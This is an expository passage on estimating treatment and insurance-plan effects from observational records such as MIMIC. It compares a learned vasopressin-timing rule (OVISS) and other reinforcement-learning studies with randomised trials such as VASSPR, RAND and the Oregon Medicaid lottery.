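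On real MIMIC records, Chen and colleagues could test predictions only under the treatments that patients received. Their model's error for diastolic blood pressure two steps ahead was 0.730, against 0.736 for the best competing model, and they describe the test as a sanity check. A model that does well on this test may still be wrong about treatments the patients didn't receive, because it can predict well under current care by learning that doctors give more vasopressor to patients who are about to get worse. The models also rely on the same three causal assumptions as the g-formula. When Chen and colleagues added a hidden confounder to one simulated test, their model's error stayed fairly stable while the Causal Transformer's grew, but they caution that this is not a guarantee.

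## What a different insurance plan would have led to

A dose of norepinephrine acts on a patient who is already in intensive care, but an insurance plan can start to affect patients' health years earlier. It can influence whether someone with diabetes sees a doctor, how long they wait before calling an ambulance, which hospital admits them and how soon they leave. A database such as MIMIC covers only part of this:

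| What the plan changes | Example | What MIMIC shows |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the patient | A large deductible makes someone put off care | Nothing |
| Network | The plan pays for some hospitals and not others | Only patients who came to one hospital |
| Approvals | The insurer refuses a scan or delays a transfer | The care given, but no refused requests |
| Earlier care | Nobody treated the patient's high blood pressure | The patient's condition on arrival |
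| Admission | Milder cases stay on a ward or at home | Nobody who stayed at home |
| Treatment | Doctors choose a cheaper drug | Doses and times |
| Leaving | The patient moves to a nursing facility sooner | Time and destination, but not the reason |

Geruso, Layton and Wallace (2020), in *What Difference Does a Health Plan Make?*, call plans "bundles of mechanisms". A study that measures the effect of a whole plan therefore doesn't show which of its features caused that effect.

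### What the payer field leaves out

MIMIC-IV records a broad type of insurance for each hospital admission, such as Medicare (the US federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over), Medicaid (for people with low incomes) or private insurance. The insurance field doesn't give the plan's name, premium, deductible, network or approval rules, and the database has no fields for income or employment.

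"Private insurance" is too vague a treatment to satisfy consistency unless the plan's terms are specified. "Medicare" is also too vague, because people can get their benefits through competing private plans, called Medicare Advantage plans. The average US county had 19 of these in 2011 (Abaluck, Caceres Bravo and colleagues, 2021, *Mortality Effects and Choice Across Private Health Insurance Plans*).

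Positivity fails for older patients. *Does Medicare Save Lives?* (Card, Dobkin and Maestas, 2009) reports that in survey data from 1999 to 2003, only about 3% of people over 65 had no insurance, compared with 13% of those just under 65. An analyst estimating how 75-year-olds would have fared without insurance therefore has almost no uninsured people their age to compare them with.

Confounding is the main difficulty for patients under 65. Most people who have Medicare at that age qualified through a disability. About 12% of Americans approaching 65 had Medicare, but 24% of 64-year-olds admitted to hospital as severe emergencies did. Comparing 60-year-olds on Medicare with privately insured ones therefore mostly means comparing disabled people with people who have a job or a working spouse. Illness can also change a person's insurance. Someone who becomes too ill to work may lose an employer's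 plan and enrol in Medicaid, and an analyst who sees only the later hospital stay could blame Medicaid for poor health that began before the person enrolled.

### Who reaches intensive care

An insurance plan can also change which patients appear in the records. Suppose two plans each have 100 members with severe illness and 100 with mild illness. Under plan A, only the severely ill members reach intensive care, while under plan B all 200 do.

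| | Plan A, in intensive care | Deaths | Plan B, in intensive care | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 40 (40%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |

Under plan A, patients with mild illness stay on an ordinary ward, where 10 of them die. So 50 of 200 members die under either plan, and the choice of plan changes no patient's outcome. But the ICU records show 40% mortality for plan A and 25% for plan B.

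Comparing only the severe patients gives the right answer here, 40% under both plans. But suppose 25 of plan A's mild patients had died on the ward. Plan A would then have 65 deaths to plan B's 50, while the ICU records and the comparison of severe patients would stay the same. To detect those 15 extra deaths, an analyst needs data on all of the plan's members, including those who never reached intensive care. MIMIC-IV includes many hospital admissions without an ICU stay, which would help with the ward patients but not with people who stayed at home or went to another hospital.

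Card and colleagues found this kind of selection in California's hospital records. When people turn 65 and become eligible for Medicare, admissions that are planned or don't come through the emergency department jump by 12%, and unplanned emergency admissions by about 3%. The additional patients are probably less ill than those hospitals would have admitted anyway, which would make the average patient healthier just after 65 than just before. Total admissions rise by 7%. If none of the additional patients died within 28 days, they alone would lower 28-day mortality from about 4.9% to the 4.6% observed just after 65.

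Insurance also affects when patients leave. Transfers between units of the same hospital rose by 25% at age 65, apparently because more patients moved to the hospital's skilled nursing unit. A death after such a move does not count as an ICU death, so a plan that pays for earlier transfers could appear to make intensive care safer. Card and colleagues avoided this problem by using death records, which include deaths outside hospital.

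### What offline reinforcement learning can estimate

Offline reinforcement learning can still estimate the part of an insurance plan's effect that comes from changes in bedside decisions. For example, an insurer that pays a fixed sum per stay gives hospitals a reason to move patients out of intensive care sooner. A researcher could write this as a target policy, such as "transfer the patient after 12 hours without a vasopressor", and estimate its value from the records. The records must include enough patients whom doctors transferred that early, as well as the doctors' reasons for their transfer decisions.

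Such an estimate assumes that the plan doesn't change which patients arrive or how ill they are. In the example above, if a new plan lowers mortality among severe patients from 40% to 38% by changing their treatment, deaths among the 200 members drop from 50 to 48. Suppose the plan also pays for earlier clinic visits, so that 20 of the 100 severe patients arrive with mild illness instead and have the same 10% mortality as other mild patients. Deaths then fall to 80 × 38% + 120 × 10% = 42.4. The plan prevents 7.6 deaths, but off-policy evaluation of the bedside policy would count only two of them.

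Some researchers have applied offline reinforcement learning to decisions closer to an insurer's own. In Medicaid care management, nurses and community health workers contact members with complex needs, partly to prevent medical crises. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) used records from their employer, Waymark, in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*. Staff choose among nine actions, such as sending a text message, helping with benefits, visiting the member at home or doing nothing for now. The reward is negative after an adverse event and zero otherwise. A companion paper, *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025), counts unplanned emergency visits and hospital admissions as adverse events.

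Basu and colleagues first predict each member's risk of an adverse event. They then set a separate risk limit for each group, for instance by race or sex, so that about the same share of each group's records counts as safe. In another version, the limits cap the rate of adverse events among the safe records. They then train a model to predict the staff's choices in the safe records. The method is therefore close to behaviour cloning, and fitted Q-evaluation gave the two almost identical values, −0.165941 for the new method and −0.165938 for cloning. Basu and colleagues attribute such ties to rare adverse events and a deliberately simple evaluation model, and advise against reading much into them.

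The study also ran conservative Q-learning as a check, which gave estimated values from −4.3 to +4.2 over nine runs, with six above zero. A positive value is impossible when no reward is above zero, so these estimates are useless for comparing policies. The study offers no evidence that a different outreach policy would have kept more members out of hospital. Even a clear gain would have applied to only one service that a plan provides, and would not have shown what happens when people change plans.

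### Experiments with coverage and plans

The most reliable evidence about the effects of insurance plans comes from studies that assigned coverage at random. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in the 1970s, randomly assigned participants to plans with different deductibles and coinsurance, the share of each bill that the patient pays. *The health conditions and the health care consumption of the uninsured* notes that the plans also had a fairly low cap on each patient's total payments. Geruso and colleagues cite the experiment's finding that average spending differed by 30% between people who paid nothing and people who paid 95% of each bill up to the cap.

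Patients in the RAND experiment who had to pay for care were no less likely to go to an emergency department with the most serious conditions, such as chest pain. This suggests that price has little effect on who arrives with an acute, life-threatening illness, although Card and colleagues point out that such studies are too small to detect a change of 3%. The comparison is valid if participants didn't drop out for reasons related to their plan. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of insurers' networks or approvals than about the effects of prices.

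In 2008, Oregon had too few Medicaid places for low-income adults, so it drew about 30,000 names by lottery from a waiting list of almost 90,000 and let the winners apply. *The Oregon Experiment* (Baicker, Taubman and colleagues, 2013) analysed interviews and health measurements taken about two years later from 12,229 people in the Portland area. Many winners never applied or turned out to be ineligible, so winning raised the chance of having Medicaid by only 24.1 percentage points.

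Baicker and colleagues compared all lottery winners with all losers, because comparing only the winners who enrolled with the losers would have brought back selection: those groups differed in more than their luck. They used the lottery as an instrument, which in effect divides each difference between winners and losers by 0.241. They estimate that Medicaid lowered the share of people who screened positive for depression by 9.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.60 to 16.70), from 30% among the losers. The corresponding difference between winners and losers is about 2.2 points. The estimate assumes that winning affected health only through Medicaid.

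Medicaid also raised medical spending by about 35% and nearly eliminated catastrophic medical bills. It had no significant effect on blood pressure, cholesterol or glycated haemoglobin, a measure of long-term blood sugar. At least for blood sugar, the study was too small to detect the expected effect. More people took diabetes drugs, and *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates that this would lower average glycated haemoglobin by 0.05 points, well within the margin of error.

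According to the summary, Medicaid also made people 30% more likely to be admitted to hospital and raised the number of emergency visits by about 40%. The increase in admissions came mainly from those that didn't start in the emergency department, the same kind that jumps at age 65. A program trained with the reward from the care management studies would count much of this extra care as harm, even though people with Medicaid reported better health.

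The lottery can't show long-run effects because Oregon offered Medicaid to the losers after two years, as one of the study's leaders told the American Society of Health Economists. Its results also describe some people on the waiting list better than others. Hattab, Doherty and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity within the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, found that the lottery's effect on coverage varied by age and race, and the estimates give more weight to groups where that effect was larger.

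Neither experiment showed how much one insurer's plan differs from another's when patients pay the same. Geruso and colleagues studied this in New York City, where Medicaid patients paid nothing for care under any of ten private plans. The state randomly assigned a plan to people who didn't choose one in time. The researchers followed 65,591 of these assigned adults between 2008 and 2012, mostly for six months each, and the adults spent over 90% of that time in their assigned plan. Spending was about 30% lower in the cheapest plan than in the most expensive one. In the published article, Geruso, Layton and Wallace (2023) put the difference at 25% or more.

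The plans paid similar prices, so the savings in the cheaper ones came from members receiving less care. The cheaper plans cut valuable services, such as cancer screening and drugs for chronic conditions, and did not clearly reduce wasteful ones. Avoidable hospital admissions, such as those for asthma or complications of diabetes, were 15% more likely in the six low-spending plans than in the three medium-spending ones. Some of these patients would appear in ICU records, but the records would not show that better clinic care might have prevented the admission.

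The random assignment also let Geruso and colleagues test the usual method, which compares people who chose their own plans. Even after detailed adjustment, including for spending before people joined, this method exaggerated the differences between plans, because sicker people tended to choose plans that provided more care. Few studies can adjust for as much, so this is strong evidence against using such comparisons to estimate the size of a plan's effect.

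It is less clear how the cheaper plans held back care. Wallace, in *What Does a Provider Network Do?*, used random assignment of over 50,000 New York Medicaid enrollees and found that those with narrower networks used fewer services, both needed and unneeded. But in the ten-plan study, differences in which doctors and clinics patients used explained only 10 to 20% of the variation in spending. Geruso and colleagues suspect that approval rules played a part, but they couldn't test this because insurance claims don't record care patients never received. They assume that being assigned to a plan affects care only through enrolment in it. Their results may not carry over to people who pick a plan carefully, although those people and the assigned enrollees had similar overall spending.

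### Turning 65

Card and colleagues studied the patients most like those in an ICU database. They compared people admitted to California hospitals just before their 65th birthday with people admitted just after it. This design, called *regression discontinuity*, assumes that nothing else relevant to survival changes abruptly at that age.

The jump in admissions at 65 would violate this assumption, so Card and colleagues looked for illnesses that can't wait. Hospitals admit fewer people at weekends when a condition can be put off until Monday. If it can't, two sevenths of admissions should fall on a Saturday or Sunday. The researchers kept only diagnoses close to that share, which left 425,315 emergency admissions of people aged 60 to 70 between 1992 and 2002. Of these, 24,328 were for respiratory failure, with a 28-day mortality of 22.5%.

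In this group, neither the number of admissions nor the mortality predicted from diagnosis and other characteristics jumped at 65. The share of patients with Medicare as their main insurer rose by about 47 percentage points, and the share without insurance fell by 8. In the fully adjusted models, mortality within seven days fell from 5.1% by 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points, and the difference lasted for at least nine months.

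Gaining insurance can't explain the whole drop in mortality. If a one-point reduction came entirely from the 8% of patients who would otherwise have been uninsured, their mortality would have had to fall by 12.5 points, more than twice the average death rate. Patients who switched to Medicare from other insurance must have benefited too, perhaps because Medicare had fewer restrictions. They received slightly more treatment, with about 4% more procedures and 2.6% higher list charges. Card and colleagues could not determine whether the extra treatment saved lives or other changes did, such as faster treatment. An offline estimate of different bedside decisions would address only treatment after admission.

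Earlier studies found no drop in mortality at 65 in the population as a whole. That doesn't contradict this result, because only about 1.5% of 65-year-olds die in a year. Card and colleagues calculate that even a trial with 100,000 people in each arm could detect only effects on annual mortality of around 7% or larger.

### When a plan closes

Abaluck and colleagues asked whether some Medicare Advantage plans keep their members alive longer than others. Annual mortality averaged 4.7%. After adjusting for members' age, sex, race and Medicaid eligibility, and for chance variation, they found that mortality had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points between plans in the same county. Without the adjustment for members' characteristics, it was 1.6 points, which overstates the spread by 45%.

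The remaining differences could reflect how healthy each plan's members were to begin with. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues used plan closures, which force people to switch plans. Most people otherwise stay in the plan they have, and those who have to leave a plan with high mortality tend to move to a more typical one. If plans affect survival, mortality among these people should fall by about as much as the difference in recorded mortality between their old and new plans.

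Plans' recorded mortality did predict what happened to members whose plan closed. Among people in plans with recorded mortality one point above average, those whose plan closed moved to plans with recorded mortality 0.72 points lower than the plans of those whose plan stayed open. Their own mortality was 0.76 points lower. The ratio of the second difference to the first is 1.06, with a standard error of 0.10, and other versions of the main analysis gave ratios between 1.03 and 1.13. A ratio of 0 would have meant that recorded mortality is unrelated to a plan's effect on its members' mortality.

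Three conditions have to hold:

- Closures must change the recorded mortality of the plans people are in, which the data confirm.
- The link between a plan's recorded mortality and its members' underlying health must be the same whether or not the plan closes. Age, sex, race and Medicaid eligibility gave little sign of a difference.
- People who lose their plan must not move to plans that are systematically better or worse than recorded mortality predicts. This could fail if being forced to choose makes people better at spotting good plans. Abaluck and colleagues found only a negligible difference in the plan features they could measure.

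Recorded mortality was 0.43 points higher in plans that charged $100 more a month, because sicker people had chosen them. The analysis of closures found that these plans lowered mortality by 0.58 points. Raising a plan's premium wouldn't necessarily save lives, since expensive plans may differ in many other ways. The government's star ratings, meant to help people choose, showed no significant relationship with a plan's effect on mortality.

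The study supports predictions about groups of plans, such as the average effect of moving people to plans with lower recorded mortality, but the figure for any single plan can still be badly biased. Abaluck and colleagues consider it plausible that plans affect survival through their choice of hospitals, because mortality differs about as much between hospitals as between plans, but they lacked the data to test this. If this is the main route, even detailed records from a single hospital, such as those in MIMIC, would miss most of a plan's effect.

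## Comparing the estimates with randomised trials and bedside use

Researchers seldom find out whether an estimate from records was right, because there is usually no trial to compare it with. Vasopressin is an exception. In March 2025 one team published a learned rule for when to start the drug, and in October 2026 another published a randomised trial of starting it early or late.

### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

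The rule comes from *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), in which Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used the records of 14,453 patients with septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine. They learned the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They then tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere: 3,056 in MIMIC-IV, 910 in eICU and 6,251 at the 18 hospitals of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC).

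Every hour, for up to 120 hours after the onset of shock, the program chose between starting vasopressin and waiting. The state included 14 measurements that change over time, together with facts such as age and weight. The reward was the mix of survival and short-term improvements described earlier. In the external hospitals, the rule and the clinicians differed as follows (medians, with the middle half of patients in brackets):

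| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose at the start, µg/kg/min | 0.37 (0.17–0.69) | 0.20 (0.08–0.45) |
| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 (1–14) | 4 (1–8) |
| SOFA score | 9 (6–12) | 7 (5–10) |
| Lactate, mmol/L | 3.6 (1.8–6.8) | 2.5 (1.7–4.9) |

Clinicians' use of vasopressin varied a lot between hospitals. At UPMC they gave it to 24% of patients and started it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.6. In MIMIC-IV nearly half the patients received it, starting at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.28. The rule's median start in MIMIC-IV was an hour later than the doctors', so it differed from them mainly in how many patients would get the drug and only slightly in how soon.

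Using weighted importance sampling, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that the rule would earn 31 more points of reward than the clinicians did (95% confidence interval 15 to 52), although in the held-out California patients the interval ran from −48 to 129. They also compared hours when care agreed with the rule with hours when it did not, after weighting for charted differences between patients. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91; E-value 1.46). If mortality is 33%, that odds ratio would correspond to a fall to 28.5%, or one fewer death for every 22 patients.

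Few patients received the care that the rule recommended. In the external hospitals, it recommended vasopressin for 8,884 patients, but clinicians gave the drug to only 3,186, so at least 5,698 of the 8,884 never got it. Among 2,362 patients who were recommended vasopressin and received it, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour. If all these counts refer to the external hospitals, about 510 other patients neither received the drug nor had it recommended. Together with the 338, they would make up roughly 850 patients, or 8%, whose care matched the rule throughout, and most of these patients were never recommended vasopressin.

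The association with mortality also weakened when the researchers changed the set-up:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death when care agreed with the rule |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| ICU and hospital features added, UPMC only | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | not significant |
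| Equal weight for each part of the reward | not significant |

With hourly steps, a death 48 hours away has 62% of the weight of an immediate one if the discount factor is 0.99, but only 9% if it is 0.95. Changing a setting can also change the treatment rule that is learned, so a weaker result may only mean that the new rule is worse. But nobody could have known in advance whether one-hour or two-hour steps were right, and the estimated benefit is significant with only one of them.

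Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, propose a checklist for clinicians reading such studies, with OVISS as the example. They note that the short-term rewards can outweigh the penalty for death. Giving every part of the reward equal weight makes mortality count for even less, so they suggest an analysis in which the short-term rewards can never exceed that penalty, which would be a useful check. Their other suggestion, to try discount factors between 0.5 and 0.7, would reveal little about survival, because even at 0.7 an outcome one day away counts for about 0.02% of its full value.

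OVISS lacked data on the source of the infection and on when surgeons dealt with it, and Murray and colleagues add antibiotics and other vasopressors to these gaps. Kalimouttou and colleagues looked for hidden confounding with two negative controls. In the first, the outcome was whether a patient died in an odd or an even hour, and agreement with the rule made no significant difference (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). This test could hardly have detected hidden differences in severity, because a sicker patient, such as one with mottled skin, is more likely to die but no more likely to die in an odd hour than an even one.

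The second control replaced the learned rule with a fixed rule of starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock in every patient. Kalimouttou and colleagues used this as a treatment rule that should have no effect, and again there was no significant association with mortality (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). It is also the closest thing in OVISS to a policy of starting early for everyone, and the estimate does not suggest a benefit.

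### The VASSPR trial

VASSPR, run by the health system Intermountain Health at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, tested such a policy. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a design close to that of the target trial described earlier. The two share the same thresholds (0.1 and 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine or an equivalent dose of similar drugs), the same dose of vasopressin and the same main outcome, death within 28 days.

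Each hospital started with a randomly chosen threshold and switched to the other every month, so both groups came from the same hospitals and seasons. The computer's standard order form for septic shock included vasopressin with that month's threshold, and nurses started the drug when the patient's dose reached it. Doctors could choose another threshold or leave vasopressin out. The analysis grouped every patient by the threshold the hospital was using when treatment began, whatever the doctor then did.

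The investigators enrolled 3,959 adults between February 2024 and July 2025 and published the results in *JAMA*. The early threshold did not improve survival, shorten hospital stays or speed recovery, according to Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026). Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports no improvement in mortality or other outcomes. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common in the early group. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concludes that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before adding an expensive drug.

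Observational data also show a faint sign of harm from early use. At de Nadal's hospital, 9 of the 19 patients (47.4%) who started vasopressin below the protocol's threshold developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, compared with 5 of the 38 (13.2%) who passed the threshold without getting the drug. These are too few patients to support a conclusion.

A result of "no significant difference" does not rule out a modest effect. Peltan and colleagues planned for 2,050 patients, which would have given an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. With 3,959 patients and the same assumptions, the trial could detect a difference of about 3.9 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval should extend about 3 points either side of the estimate.

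Two things shrink any effect measured in VASSPR. The trial enrolled patients as soon as they received a vasopressor, and Peltan and colleagues expected only 70% of them to reach a dose of 0.1. The other 30% would get the same care under either threshold. The target trial described earlier avoids this by starting follow-up at 0.1. Some doctors in VASSPR will also have ignored the month's threshold.

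If the odds ratio from OVISS were the true effect of starting early, mortality among patients who reach 0.1 would fall from the 40% the planners assumed to 35.1%. Averaged over everyone enrolled, the fall would be about 3.5 percentage points, which the trial had about a two in three chance of detecting. If the threshold changed the care of only 60% of the patients who reached 0.1, the difference would be about 2.1 points and the chance of detecting it about 30%. So VASSPR is good evidence against a large average benefit from recommending the early threshold, but much weaker evidence against a benefit of one or two points.

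### How far the trial contradicts OVISS

Doctors were already using OVISS to argue for starting vasopressin sooner. The review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, for example, bases its suggestion that vasopressin may be better started at lower norepinephrine doses than guidelines suggest partly on the rule learned in OVISS. After VASSPR, the claim that starting earlier saves lives on average is hard to defend.

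The kidney results lead to the same conclusion. In OVISS, agreement with the rule was most strongly associated with kidney replacement therapy (dialysis and similar treatments), with less than half the odds of needing it (odds ratio 0.47, 0.46 to 0.49). An effect of that size should be easier to detect than one on mortality. VASSPR's second most important outcome was days alive without such treatment, which the early threshold did not improve. The OVISS interval also looks too narrow. By the study's counts, about 1,470 patients in the external hospitals began kidney replacement after the onset of shock, and with that many events the interval could be no narrower than about 0.42 to 0.52.

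Kalimouttou and colleagues had cited an older trial, VASST (2008), in support of starting vasopressin early. It compared adding vasopressin with giving more norepinephrine. Critical Care Reviews lists its 28-day mortality as 35.4% with vasopressin and 39.3% without (risk ratio 0.90, 0.75 to 1.08). Among patients with less severe shock, 90-day mortality was 35.8% with vasopressin and 46.1% without (0.78, 0.61 to 0.99). But VASST, like the trials behind the guideline, tested whether to add vasopressin, not when to add it. The evidence that the drug works better in milder shock was also weak, since the difference in effect between the two severity groups had a p-value of 0.10.

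There is a reasonable defence of OVISS, which is that VASSPR tested fixed thresholds and the learned rule is individual. A quarter of the rule's starts came at norepinephrine doses below 0.08 and a quarter at doses above 0.45, so its advice lies on both sides of the two thresholds in the trial. An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose an early start helps 100 patients and harms 100 others:

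| | Deaths if all start early | Deaths if all start late | Deaths if each starts at the better time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients whom an early start helps | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 100 patients whom an early start harms | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| All 200 | 70 (35%) | 70 (35%) | 60 (30%) |

A trial comparing the policies in the first two columns would find no difference, however many patients it enrolled, but a rule that chose treatment for each patient individually could prevent one death in seven.

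Kalimouttou and colleagues found that three fixed rules were associated with higher odds of death than the clinicians' care. But all three rules start the drug late, when lactate exceeds 4, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7, or when blood pressure is still below target more than 12 hours after onset. Murray and colleagues object that these rules are not clinically relevant and propose starting at a lactate above 2, a norepinephrine dose above 0.25, or six hours from onset. Doing better than a rule that starts at a norepinephrine dose of 0.7 does not show that the learned rule would do better than one that starts at 0.1 or 0.4.

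The defence also works only if some patients do worse with an early start, as in the second row of the example, and OVISS provides little evidence of such patients. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, so most of its advice was to give the drug to more people. Among the patients for whom it advised against vasopressin throughout, treatment that matched the rule had no clear association with death. The learned rule may still be better than either threshold, but the argument for it now depends on the part of OVISS with the least evidence behind it.

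### Less fluid and more vasopressor

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Two trials have compared strategies that differ in this way.

CLOVERS (2023) enrolled 1,563 patients at 60 US centres whose blood pressure stayed low after one to three litres of fluid. For the next 24 hours, one group received vasopressors first and less fluid, and the other received more fluid before any vasopressor. The first group received about two litres less fluid. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before going home. The difference was 0.9 percentage points in favour of less fluid (95% confidence interval from 4.4 points better to 2.6 points worse).

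ARISE FLUIDS, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in June 2026, made a similar comparison in 1,000 patients, starting in the emergency department. Its main outcome was days alive and out of hospital up to day 90. A clinician who rated the trial for McMaster PLUS, a service that selects new medical studies, wrote that it showed no survival benefit from either approach. According to comments on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, fluid collected in the lungs of 5.0% of patients given more fluid, against 0.6% of the other group, and deaths were somewhat more common with early vasopressors, though not significantly so. A rater also objects that the fluid group did not get the 30 mL/kg required by US rules, so the trial may have compared a low volume with a moderate one.

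These results make the AI Clinician's reported value, which implied preventing nearly all deaths, even harder to believe. If the general shift from fluid to vasopressors explained that benefit, CLOVERS should have found a large difference, but its confidence interval excludes any gain above 4.4 percentage points in the patients it enrolled.

Neither trial tested the AI Clinician. Both compared broad strategies in the first hours of treatment, while the program recommends doses every four hours for up to three days and can suggest more fluid for one patient and less for another. The trials are therefore evidence that shifting treatment in the direction the program recommends on average doesn't improve survival, but they don't show whether its doses for individual patients are good.

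ARISE FLUIDS is also relevant to the design of rewards. Two strategies with similar survival can differ in how many patients end up with fluid in their lungs, but a reward based only on survival would score them about the same.

### Evaluating a learned rule on trial data

The data from a trial of fixed strategies can also serve to test an individual rule. Suppose a trial enrols 400 patients, 200 of each type in the example above, and assigns half of each type to start early. In each group of 100, the deaths match the table. An analyst then picks out the patients whose assigned strategy happened to be the one that the rule would have chosen:

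| | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned strategy agrees with the rule | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Assigned strategy disagrees with the rule | 200 | 80 (40%) |

Both arms of this trial have 35% mortality, but the trial still shows the benefit of the rule. The analysis is importance sampling with known weights, because every patient had a probability of one half of getting each strategy. Unlike a comparison by agreement in hospital records, this one is fair, because randomisation determined whose treatment agreed with the rule.

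VASSPR would be a natural place to try this. Peltan and colleagues say that other researchers may request the de-identified data once the main results are out. An analyst would first have to reduce the OVISS rule to a choice between 0.1 and 0.4 for each patient, because the trial has no randomised data on other thresholds. The analyst should also fix that version before seeing any outcomes, or the search for a good rule will again favour rules that did well by chance. Because doctors in the trial were free to ignore the recommended threshold, the analysis would estimate the effect of recommending it.

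Grolleau and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing renal replacement therapy initiation in the intensive care unit*, used MIMIC-III to learn when to start dialysis in patients with severe kidney injury, with up to three daily decisions. They tested the resulting rules on 1,068 patients from the two AKIKI trials, which had randomised patients to earlier or later dialysis. The more cautious rule started dialysis within three days in 14% of patients, compared with 38% under current best practice. Patients would have gained an estimated 14.9 days alive and out of hospital by day 60, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 3.2 days to a gain of 39.2.

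This is a stronger test than any on MIMIC alone. Its main weakness, as the interval shows, is that a trial large enough to compare two arms can be too small to evaluate a rule that matched only some patients' care. The trial also randomised patients to a strategy at entry, while the learned rule makes a new decision each day, so part of the comparison still depends on adjusting for doctors' reasons for their treatment decisions.

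### From the records to the bedside

In a *shadow-mode* study, a program runs on current patients' data, but the doctors treating them don't see its advice. Such a study can reveal practical faults that don't show up in old records. A lactate result that the program needs at 02:00 may not reach it until 03:00, or a nurse may chart a change of dose an hour late. Doctors can also review the advice afterwards and count how often it would have been dangerous. But nobody's treatment changes, so a shadow-mode study can't measure whether the advice helps. Comparing patients whose care happened to match the hidden advice with those whose care didn't would introduce the same confounding as in the old records.

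Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe doses of two drugs for patients described in written cases. For some patients, the doctors also saw a dose suggested by an AI system, with or without a simple explanation. The suggestions shifted their prescriptions, but adding the explanation did not shift them further. There was also no relation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

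Suppose a doctor would give norepinephrine at 0.10, the program recommends 0.30, and the doctor compromises on 0.20. This dose follows neither the behaviour policy nor the target policy, so an estimate of the target policy's value doesn't apply. A researcher could use the results of experiments with written cases to model how doctors compromise, and then estimate the value of the resulting policy. These experiments can't show whether the final doses are better, and doctors may be readier to follow a suggestion when there is no real patient.

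Insulin is one of the few treatments for which a learned policy has been tried on hospital patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which 16 inpatients received the doses their system recommended. Average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The trial had no control group, and glucose tends to fall anyway when hospital staff adjust a patient's insulin. The result therefore shows that the system can be used on a ward, but not that it chooses doses better than a doctor. Insulin is also a relatively easy case, because its effect on glucose appears within hours and staff can correct a bad dose soon afterwards.

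In sepsis, the outcome that matters is survival, and testing for an effect on it takes far more patients. Murray and colleagues compare studies of AI tools in actual use to the phase 3 trials required for a new drug, and OVISS has had no such study. A workable trial could follow the model of VASSPR, with a hospital adding the learned rule's advice to its order form only in alternate months. Europa Press reports that Intermountain is already using VASSPR's infrastructure for further studies.

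The size of such a trial depends on how much of the estimated benefit is real. If the advice lowered mortality from 33% to 28.5%, as the OVISS odds ratio implies, a trial of about 3,300 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. If the true reduction were two percentage points, it would need about 17,000 patients for the same chance, more than four times as many as VASSPR enrolled in 18 months.
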